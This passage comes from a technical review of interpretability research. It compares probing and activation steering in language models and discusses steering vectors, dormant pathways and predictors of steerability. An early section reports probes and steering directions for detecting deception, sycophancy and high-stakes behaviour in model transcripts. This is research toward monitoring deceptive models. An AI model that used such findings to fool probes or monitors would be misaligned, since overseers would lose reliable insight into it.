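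In their main steering test, they steered the model's activations on a transcript and asked it whether the transcript showed the behaviour. They scored the effect as Marks and Tegmark did, with 0 for no change and 1 for the full difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour.

For high stakes, logistic regression on averaged tokens was the best detector on new conversations, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.737 for the mean difference. But the mean difference steered much better, scoring 1.34 at the highest strength, compared with 0.68 for the attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression.

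Deception followed a similar pattern. On the two new test sets combined, logistic regression detected it best, with an AUROC of 0.722, and the mean difference steered best. But on one of the sets, the mean difference was also the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.992. The logistic regression direction steered the wrong way on that set, from 0.087 at the most negative strength to −0.087 at the most positive. Such a reversal can happen when later layers respond to features that the probe subtracts, as in the two-dimensional example, but the experiment does not establish that this was the cause.

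For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. The mean difference at the last token was the best detector on new arithmetic questions, with an AUROC of 0.879, but the attention probe steered best, with a score of 0.77. The mean difference of averaged tokens steered erratically, scoring −0.92 at a strength that should have increased sycophancy.

The data may explain this reversal. The sycophantic and honest replies had nearly the same wording until the final answer, so averaging over tokens diluted the difference, while the attention probe could learn to put most of its weight on the answer. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token mean difference, which had detected sycophancy best and might have steered well too. The result therefore does not show that logistic regression is inherently better for steering sycophancy.

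The comparison also differs from Sadeghi and Becker's in several ways. Bajwa and Poesio did not hold the side effect constant. Instead, they scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 would cover the distance between the class averages along that direction. This distance is shorter along any direction other than the mean difference, so logistic regression got a shorter push and may have been at a disadvantage. They also used the mean difference to choose the layers. For high stakes and sycophancy, they steered at layers 6 to 10 but probed at layers 20 and 19, respectively, so the probing and steering results for each fitting method come from different depths.

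Steering had much less effect on what the model wrote. When Bajwa and Poesio had another language model rate its new replies, the ratings on new test sets hardly changed for deception or high stakes. For sycophancy, steering with the mean difference at a strength of 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, but coherence was only 4.17. At the same strength, the model had become less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. A direction can therefore change a model's judgement of a text in one way and its own behaviour in another, so the best direction for steering depends on which we want to change.

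## How do decoding and steering come apart in trained models?

Researchers can often decode information from a trained model but fail to steer the model with it. They can also sometimes steer along a direction from which they decode nothing. Few published cases show either result clearly, because the probe was often weak, or the probe and the steering vector concerned different things.

### Correcting wrong answers

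Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mistakes on medical exam questions. The model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu labelled a long wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right at least six times out of ten. These answers made up 31% of wrong answers. The model can evidently solve these questions, so its errors on them look like good candidates for steering.

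Liu tested 29 configurations of fixed steering on 1,273 new questions. Some used the average activation on correct answers minus the average on overthinking, and others used probe weights, several layers at once, subspaces of up to five dimensions, or vectors taken from the end of the prompt. None reliably improved accuracy. The main method changed it by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The steering was strong enough to change 38–56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely. Liu also steered refusal successfully with the same code.

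The decodable signal was weak, which limits what this failure shows. The abstract gives 71.6% as the probe's balanced accuracy, but the body of the paper gives it as plain accuracy, only 4.9 points above the 66.7% from always guessing the larger class. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, is 62.3%. The probe recognised 90% of other mistakes but only 34% of overthinking. It also distinguished overthinking from other mistakes, not right answers from wrong ones. A second probe, which compared overthinking with correct answers, reached 81.5%. Steering based on that stronger signal raised the model's accuracy by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and stronger steering lowered it by 3.8 points.

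Timing is also a problem, because Liu took most activations from the last token of a finished response. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe for overthinking was only 54.4% accurate (chance was 50%). Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is answering, and a vector computed from finished answers may reflect the result of a mistake more than its cause.

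Liu argues that 29 results near zero together rule out a real gain of 2.5 points. But each configuration had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect, and the configurations are not independent tests because they use the same test questions and many closely related vectors.

Liu also erased the overthinking direction at layer 16, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across ten directions. In the abstract, Liu attributes this result to LEACE, the erasure method described earlier. But according to a footnote, Liu removed each activation's whole component along the mean difference, and full LEACE remains untested. A variant that adjusted for variation within the classes lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not significant. The random directions are also a weak baseline, because a random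 direction in 4,096 dimensions usually accounts for much less of the activations' variation than a mean difference does.

Liu attributes both results to entanglement. About 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with a general direction between right and wrong answers, and steering every response along that general direction lowered the score by 12.1 points. The refusal direction, which did steer the model, has almost no overlap with the general direction. Steering along the overthinking direction may therefore disturb computation that the model needs to answer correctly. Liu acknowledges that the data would fit equally well if the overthinking direction were itself a necessary part of correct reasoning.

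A small neural network that computed a different edit for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right answers wrong. This is one modest result among many tests, but it suggests the right edit may depend on the question.

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with a much stronger signal. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to combine six given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including where it backtracks. Towards the end of the search, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

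The steering vectors were probe weights, mean differences, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In tests on 256 new puzzles, mean differences at best corrected five answers and made four correct ones wrong, while optimised vectors at best corrected five and made three wrong. Steering all 22 attention heads with probe weights corrected three and made seven wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

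A fixed vector may be unable to correct these answers even if the model uses the decoded signal. To reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model should start with 10 × 50, not 6 × 75. Other puzzles need different first steps, so no single vector can supply the right one for every puzzle. Refusal and positive sentiment, by contrast, require roughly the same change on every prompt, so the failure to steer correctness is weak evidence about such concepts. The probes were also most accurate at the end of the search, when there was little left to steer.

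### Features inside a truth probe

Some directions affect behaviour even though many of the features most aligned with them do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* found such a case by splitting a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ,

where the dᵢ are fixed directions and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero for any given input. Each direction with its strength is a feature, and there were 16,384 of them here. The probe's score is then approximately

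w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + … + fₘ(w·dₘ).

The earlier figure of up to 27% of answers flipped comes from removing a set of 54 shared features, which are both aligned with the probe (a large w·dᵢ) and influential on the model's output. With 16 features in each set, removing the shared features flipped an average of 12% of answers over five runs, compared with 6% for the features most aligned with the probe and under 1% for random ones.

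The formula explains part of the gap. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment multiplied by its strength, so a perfectly aligned feature that is rarely active contributes almost nothing. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the score flipped 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared set did. Only three of those 16 were also among the 16 most aligned. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%. The probe had therefore found a direction that the model uses, and the dissociation in the paper's title applies to one way of ranking the features within that direction.

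It is less clear that the direction represents truth. The prompt told the model to answer deceptively, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33% after the intervention. Of the 90 answers that flipped in one test, 86 changed from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few "False" answers to flip, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The removed features may support a tendency to answer "True" as much as a judgement that the statement is true.

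### Brackets and counting

We seldom know which information a language model needs for a task, but we do for the bracket matching that Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) study in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings such as ([{}]), with at least 20 types of bracket. Each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, so the model has to find that bracket.

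They tested three quantities: depth, which is the number of brackets still open; the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by the nested pairs; and the type of the bracket to be closed. The accuracy in the table is the share of closing brackets that are correct, counting only those at least ten positions after their partners.

| Quantity | Decodability | Intervention | Change in accuracy |
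|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation of 0.67 with the true value | Remove the probe's direction from the activation | 0 |
| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 | Remove two dimensions that the probe uses | 0 (−0.20 for two random dimensions) |
| Bracket to be closed | 100% accuracy | Block attention to that bracket | −0.97 (−0.01 for a random bracket) |

The second layer's attention step is essential to the model's correct answer. When Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket so that the model made a mistake, restoring the original activation immediately after this step always corrected the answer, while restoring it before the step did not help.

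The evidence that the model does not use depth and distance is weaker. Distance was barely decodable, since the probe's squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average. Accuracy was also measured only on the type of the next bracket, which does not depend on depth. The most telling result comes from an extra test on the type of the bracket to be closed. The model needs this information, and a linear probe decoded it from the activations without error, but removing the probe's direction did much less damage than blocking attention. Removing a direction at that point can therefore have little effect even when the model needs the information.

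Another test suggests that the directions that seemed unused do matter in attention, which compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others. When the researchers removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the model's attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. Removing 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions is a large change in itself, but the result still makes it hard to conclude that the network stores this information without using it.

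*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives clearer evidence that the location of an intervention matters. The paper studies a vision transformer that counts objects in images. The model divides an image into patches, each with its own activation, and computes its answer from the activation of an extra classification token. Huang and Chang copied activations from one image to another and checked whether the predicted count changed accordingly.

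In the middle layers, probes could decode the count only weakly from patches that contained objects. But copying such a patch's activation from an image with two objects to the same object in an image with one changed the prediction from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations had no effect on the prediction. Probes on the classification token reached over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying its activation changed the prediction only in the final layers.

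Huang and Chang suggest that attention moves information about the count from the patches to the classification token in the middle layers. The count can then still be readable from the patches without affecting the model's answer. After the last attention step, the patches cannot affect the answer, because the model reads it from the classification token alone. In the middle layers, attention may still be adding information to the classification token, which would overwrite what the researchers copied there.

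Copying a whole activation differs from steering because it replaces everything in that activation, so the effect in the middle layers does not establish that a single vector for the count exists there. With more objects, copying usually moved the prediction toward the correct count but did not always restore it fully.

### Adding a task and decoding its answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports many apparent examples of steering without decoding. It covers 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's first letter, in six models. For each task, the function vector is the average activation at the end of prompts with 15 worked examples, minus the average for prompts with none. The study tested decodability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to activations from earlier layers, and checked whether the correct answer was among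 the ten highest-scoring tokens.

A task counted as steerable if the steered model's accuracy exceeded 10%, and as decodable if the lens's accuracy did. Both steering and decoding succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in ten, only decoding in three, and neither in one. On the first-letter task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering reached 96% accuracy, while the lens's accuracy was at most 5% at any layer. On the capitals task in the base version of the model, steering reached 88% and the lens 6%.

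However, the vector adds the task of naming a capital, whereas the lens is used to look for the answer, in activations from prompts run without the vector. The same vector works for every country, so it cannot contain "Paris". A fairer comparison would test whether a probe can decode the task by distinguishing prompts with worked examples from prompts without them. It almost certainly can, because the function vector is the difference between the two class means, and Belrose and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some linear predictor beats a constant predictor whenever those means differ.

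These results therefore show that steering can work before the answer is readable, but not that a model can be steered along a contrast that no linear probe can read. The vectors usually worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers generally became readable only after layer 20. The layers in between presumably carry out the task that the vector specifies.

Scoring may also account for some of the gap. Steering counted as successful if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. This makes success especially easy for first letters, since an output that repeats the input word also contains its first letter. The results for capitals in base Llama also suggest a scoring problem. Even after steering, the correct capital was among the lens's top ten tokens in no more than 8% of cases at any layer. The logit lens at the last layer reproduces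 the model's next-token prediction, so the capital should have appeared there if the steered model had usually begun its reply with it.

A small nonlinear probe decoded the answer in five of the ten combinations where only steering had worked. For first letters in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the lens decoded the answer 8% of the time and the nonlinear probe 91%. The same kind of probe reached 35% when fitted on shuffled answers.

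This control was essential for another task, naming an object's colour. The probes put the correct colour in their top ten 82–88% of the time, but probes fitted on shuffled answers reached 88–99%. There are so few common colours that a list of ten nearly always includes the right one.

The other five combinations remain unexplained, but each task had fewer than 100 words, so a fitted probe had little data to learn from. The study did not fit an ordinary linear probe for the answers, so it does not directly test linear decodability.

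### A subspace that corrects answers

A direction can steer a model towards correct answers even if it contains no information about what is correct. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports such a case in three language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. The paper used distributed alignment search, which repeatedly copies the part of the activation inside a subspace from one input to another and adjusts the subspace until the copying changes the model's answer as intended.

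The search found a subspace that encoded the model's own prediction rather than the arithmetic truth, even though intervening on it could turn wrong answers into right ones. On new examples, a probe for the model's prediction made no errors, while a probe for the truth performed at chance.

This is possible because the researchers supply the missing information. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 17 + 26 = 43. If we copy the value in the subspace from a statement the model accepts, it correctly accepts this one too. The same intervention would also make it accept 17 + 26 = 44, so copying improves accuracy only if someone who knows the right answer chooses which value to copy.

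The two probes could disagree this sharply only because the model's predictions on those examples were unrelated to the truth. If the model had usually been right, the subspace would have predicted the truth well too, and the mistake would have been hard to notice. A test of whether a direction represents truth therefore needs enough examples that the model gets wrong.

When the models reasoned step by step, they corrected their answers without using this subspace. The subspace was sufficient to change an answer but not necessary for correcting one.

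### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a route a dormant pathway. They study patching along a direction v of length 1, which replaces an activation's component along v with the value from another input:

h → h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the other input's activation.

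Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output normally depends on x only through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, meaning it is zero for every input. If we set x = 1 and patch from an input of 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. Patching the third unit would change the output in the same way, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. Instead, the size of the patch comes from the first unit, which differs between the two inputs, and the patch affects the output through the second unit.

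In this network, a probe can read x perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output. Changing the second unit does steer the output, even though x cannot be decoded from it because it is always zero. The direction v allows both decoding and steering, since v·h = x/√2 and adding v raises the output, but it steers through a pathway the network does not normally use. Successful decoding and steering along the same direction are therefore not enough to identify how a model computes its answer.

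Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each position separately.

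Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single direction among the MLP's 3,072 hidden values, and another in the activation between layers. They then patched in values along each direction from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. The MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero, so they also tested each direction after removing the part that this matrix maps to zero.

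| What they patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the activation between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

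A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average. Replacing everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, whereas replacing one direction weakened it considerably. If the MLP normally passed on the position of the names, replacing all of it should have worked at least as well. The MLP may contain two signals about position that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because their results suggest that many MLP layers contain such directions. The direction between layers kept most of its effect, so the search method can also find directions that the model uses.

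Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how a network works, and they interpret a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that a 46.7% shift matters, because three components with shifts of this size would together change the answer.

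Wu and colleagues also show that a faithful direction can look suspicious after removing the part that doesn't affect the output. In the three-unit network, removing that part from the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5. By the same calculation, the dormant pathway's direction reaches 2.6, so the faithful direction does worse on this test. If both shortened vectors are rescaled to length 1, both raise the output to 5, and the test cannot distinguish them. In GPT-2, the contrast between patching one direction and patching the whole MLP is therefore better evidence.

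Ordinary steering with a mean difference can also activate a dormant pathway. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four activations.

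The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first activation of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network then assigns the example to class A, but only because of a unit that no natural example activates. The successful steering is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far common interventions move real activations from their usual distribution. Mean-difference patching, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search all produced activations that differed from natural ones. The difference is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues constructed a case in which an edit looks safe in one context and changes the answer in another, so testing an edit on a few prompts may not reveal the problem.

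A dormant pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants to change an output, as long as the side effects are acceptable, but it is a more serious problem for someone who wants to learn how the model represents a concept.

### Telling the causes apart

When decoding and steering disagree, there are at least six possible causes, and each calls for a different follow-up experiment.

| Cause | Example | Useful check |
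|---|---|---|
| Later layers do not read the information | Object patches in the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting model | Intervene at other layers and tokens |
| The direction is entangled with other computation | Liu's shared direction, which lowered accuracy by 12.1 points | Measure side effects, and compare with random directions that change activations equally |
| The direction is wrong | Truth probes that steered much less than the mean difference at the same layer | Try several directions, including one optimised for the output |
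| The layer is wrong | The counting model's classification token, which affected the answer only in the final layers | Repeat both decoding and steering at every layer |
| The decoder is too weak | First letters in Gemma, which a nonlinear probe could read and the logit lens could not | Fit linear and nonlinear probes, with shuffled labels as a control |
| The intervention leaves the normal range of activations | The direction in GPT-2's MLP | Compare edited activations with natural ones, and patch the whole component |

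One successful intervention is enough to show that an earlier attempt used the wrong layer or direction. Showing that a model never uses some information is much harder, because interventions strong enough to detect an effect would have to fail at every plausible layer, token and direction. Nwadike and colleagues came closest to such a search, which was feasible because their model was tiny. Steering did not reliably improve the model's answers, but it changed how much the model wrote and how often it went back to an earlier state, so even this search does not show that the model ignores these directions.

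A result may have more than one cause. Liu's failure to correct medical answers could be due to a weak signal, an entangled direction, or vectors taken too late in the response. The small gain from the nonlinear edit is slight evidence of entanglement, but we would expect the same gain if each question needed a different correction.

Before looking for any of these causes, it helps to check that the probe and the intervention concern the same thing. The function vectors added a task, while the lens was used to look for the task's answer. In the arithmetic study, the intervention was meant to change the model's representation of truth but changed its prediction. A better layer, a stronger probe or a weaker intervention would not fix either mismatch.

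## Does class separation predict whether steering will work?

On multiple-choice tests, steering along the mean difference tends to work better when the class means are far apart relative to the variation within each class. This is the best evidence for a link between how a model represents a concept and how easily we can steer it. But this relative distance can be small even when a linear probe separates the classes almost perfectly, so it is not a measure of linear separability.

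### A ratio that predicts steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai compared several measures of separation in six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 were about personality and attitudes (such as agreeableness), 5 about truth and 7 about safety. Each example pairs a question with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For each dataset and layer, they computed the mean difference Δμ on half of the examples and measured steerability on the other half. To measure it, they added λΔμ to the activations for a range of multipliers λ. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating λ to the average score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the answer that doesn't.

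The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖Δμ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The trace Tr adds up the variances of all coordinates, so the ratio compares the squared distance between the class means with the total variance within the classes. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability.

| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
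|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Alignment is the average cosine between Δμ and the activation differences of individual answer pairs. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many dimensions those differences occupy. Manifold capacity, described earlier, depends on how few random dimensions are enough for a hyperplane to separate the classes.

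The ratio remained predictive after controlling for layer, which leaves the variation between datasets, and after controlling for dataset, which leaves the variation between layers on the same dataset. Its rank correlation was 0.72 between datasets and 0.56 between layers, so it is a better guide to which behaviours are easy to steer than to which layer to use. Because neighbouring layers have similar activations, the sample is closer to 38 independent cases than to the thousand or so combinations of dataset and layer in each model. With 38 cases, a correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.86, which is still clearly positive.

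Part of the correlation may come from the definition of steerability. The steering vectors differed in length, and a longer Δμ gave a stronger push at the same λ. If later layers are linear, the slope doubles when Δμ doubles. On the personality datasets, ‖Δμ‖² alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. But in the two Llama models its correlations were only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65, so the length of the push cannot explain the whole correlation. The ratio may correlate better because later layers normalise activations, so the push's length relative to the activation matters more than its absolute length. Comparing vectors at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would be a fairer test.

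### Why the ratio is not separability

Consider again the two-dimensional example with Δμ = (1, 0), where both coordinates have variance 1 within each class. Let c be their correlation. Each covariance matrix has trace 2, so the ratio is 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25 whatever c is. The best linear separation, measured by the squared d′ of the discriminant direction, is

Δμ·Σ⁻¹Δμ = 1/(1 − c²),

which grows without limit as c approaches 1.

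| Correlation c | Signal-to-noise ratio | Best linear separation | AUROC along the mean difference | AUROC of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 5.3 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.76 | above 0.999 |

The ratio also differs from separation along the mean difference. If we add 98 independent coordinates with variance 1 that are unrelated to the concept, both AUROCs stay the same, but each trace rises from 2 to 100 and the ratio falls to 0.005.

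Manifold capacity is closer to separability because it tests whether a separating hyperplane exists, but it predicts steerability less well overall than the ratio does. The gap is smaller within one kind of dataset. On the truthfulness datasets, for example, its correlations were 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.69 to 0.86 for the ratio.

To explain why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by adding a target feature to many background features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated mean difference and the target feature's true direction. It correlated more weakly with the number of active background features (−0.33) and was unrelated to how much the feature directions overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a high ratio predicts successful steering because it indicates that the mean difference has recovered the behaviour's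 true direction.

This result is close to a mathematical consequence of how they built the data. With n independent examples per class, the error in the estimated mean difference has an average squared length of (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n. If R is the true ratio, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true mean difference is therefore about

nR / (nR + 1).

With 400 examples per class, the cosine is about 0.53 for R = 0.001 and above 0.99 for R = 0.25. The artificial classes differ only in the target feature, so sampling noise is the only source of error. Real classes may also differ in another feature, such as whether the text contains the word "not". The mean difference would then be a precise estimate of a direction that mixes the two features, and R could still be high.

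Sampling noise also seems too small to explain most failures on real data. Braun computed steering vectors from up to 150 answer pairs and compared them with vectors from all 500 pairs in each dataset. At 150 pairs, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.95 for most datasets, although the overlap between the two samples inflates this figure somewhat. Some of these datasets were still very hard to steer.

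### Examples that steering pushes the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still backfire on many examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. On about a third of the test examples, steering lowered the intended answer's score relative to the other answer's. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and we would expect 50% from a vector with no consistent effect.

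Braun and colleagues also used d′ to measure how well the mean difference separates the classes. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. The second finding is stronger evidence that separation and steering are linked, because lengthening a small steering vector changes the size of its effect but not the sign.

The vector's length matters for the first finding. In the thesis on the same experiments, Braun found that the differences within individual answer pairs had fairly similar lengths across datasets, but the length of their average, Δμ, varied more. Individual differences were about twice as long as Δμ on the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long on the hardest. If all the individual differences have length L, their average cosine with Δμ is ‖Δμ‖/L, so these ratios correspond to cosines of about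 0.5 and below 0.25. Differences that point in many directions partly cancel, so the steering vector is both short and poorly aligned with most examples.

Braun tried seven kinds of prompt for eliciting each behaviour, with and without instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same dataset had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun infers that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour. Another possible explanation is that some test questions have answers that are hard to change, since all seven vectors for a dataset were tested on the same questions.

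Braun also measured separation along the discriminant direction and found that even the datasets hardest to steer separated completely. But Braun fitted each discriminant on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and then measured separation on those same activations. By Cover's count, random labels would give the same result, so the complete separation is uninformative. In addition, d′ along the discriminant did not correlate significantly with d′ along the mean difference. Braun concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever projection we use, but the evidence supports this much better for the mean difference than for the discriminant.

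### Reading middle layers with the output layer

Another predictor is whether the model's output layer gives the correct answer when applied directly to a middle layer's activations. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured this with the logit lens, counting how often the correct answer scored highest of all tokens. The main test used 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia" for the continent of a country. Billa steered along the difference in mean activations between prompts with different answers and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose.

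Across five models, a concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the lens reached 41% accuracy on continents and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20, while both figures were zero for "ancient" against "modern". Billa combines the lens with a small nonlinear probe to define three regimes:

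| Nonlinear probe | Logit lens | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | No steering method will work |
| Succeeds | Fails | Mean-difference steering will fail, but nonlinear methods may work |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Mean-difference steering will work |

The proposed mechanism is that skip connections carry the steering vector to the output nearly unchanged, so the exact result for the final layer roughly applies. This also explains an exception, in which the steering vector for "odd" had almost no effect even though the lens often correctly classified numbers as odd or even. That vector promoted more than 13,000 other tokens more strongly than the word "odd".

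Many concepts had almost no lens accuracy or steering effect, which inflates the overall correlation. Among concepts with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but remained between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. These figures come from only 9 to 14 concepts per model.

Lens accuracy and steering effects could both depend on what the model knows. On a broader set of tasks in Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was 47–95% for prompts the model answered correctly and at most 17% for the rest. Lens accuracy in the small Qwen-1.5B also predicted steering effects in Llama-8B almost as well as Llama's own lens accuracy did (0.85 compared with 0.91). Some concepts may be easier for all these models to learn, so the model's ordinary accuracy would be a useful baseline for predicting steering effects.

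Billa also reports that logistic regression probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. On sequences such as days and months, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Billa explains the probes' accuracy by arguing that 2,304 dimensions are enough to separate any two groups, but cross-validation should have ruled that out. Unequal classes may be a better explanation. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer "November", so if the probe's task was to recognise those prompts, always guessing "other" would be 98% accurate.

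The lens is much worse at predicting whether other kinds of steering will work. The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* worked at early layers where the answer could not be decoded with the lens. Steering can also work best at a different layer from the lens. In Llama-3.1-8B, Billa found the highest lens accuracy at layers 25 to 31, while Bhattarai and Alhanai found that steering the instruction-tuned version was most effective at layer 13, on average over their datasets.

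These results are compatible if the best layer depends on what the vector adds. Billa's vectors push towards a particular word, which the output layer can decode directly. A vector that adds a task or changes an attitude needs later layers to turn it into words, so it may work better earlier. Billa's regimes are plausible for single-word answers but too strict as general rules. For a test on refusal, which has no single correct word, Billa used class separation instead of the lens. Class separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect across eight layers of a small Llama model. However, steering did not help in the first three layers, even though classification accuracy there was already 65–88%.

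### When steerability appears during training

If separation makes steering possible, the two should develop together during training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested this on saved versions of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. They lightly fine-tuned each version on dialogue so that it could follow instructions, then computed a vector for each of six emotions by finding the main direction of variation among the differences between paired prompts. They added each vector at ten layers and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output.

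Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. Earlier versions of the model could already express anger when prompted to. The anger vectors looked like noise before 48% of training. After 68%, the average projection of new anger prompts onto the vector exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less clearly.

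She and colleagues conclude that concepts become more linearly separable as training progresses and that this is associated with steerability. But they trained no probes, and a projection score does not measure how much the classes overlap. A probe might have detected anger long before training was 68% complete. The study shows that a model can express an emotion before this method can steer it, but not whether the emotion is also decodable before then.

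Another, simpler explanation for the timing is that the method failed to find the anger direction in early versions. The projections would then be small and steering would fail, even if another vector would have worked. Fitting a probe and steering along the mean difference at every saved version would show whether the representation formed late or the method only found it late.

### Evidence from open-ended text

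The strongest correlations between class separation and steering success come from multiple-choice tests. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in free text, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie. They found almost no correlation between separation and steering success (r = −0.045). With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a correlation as strong as those on multiple-choice tests.

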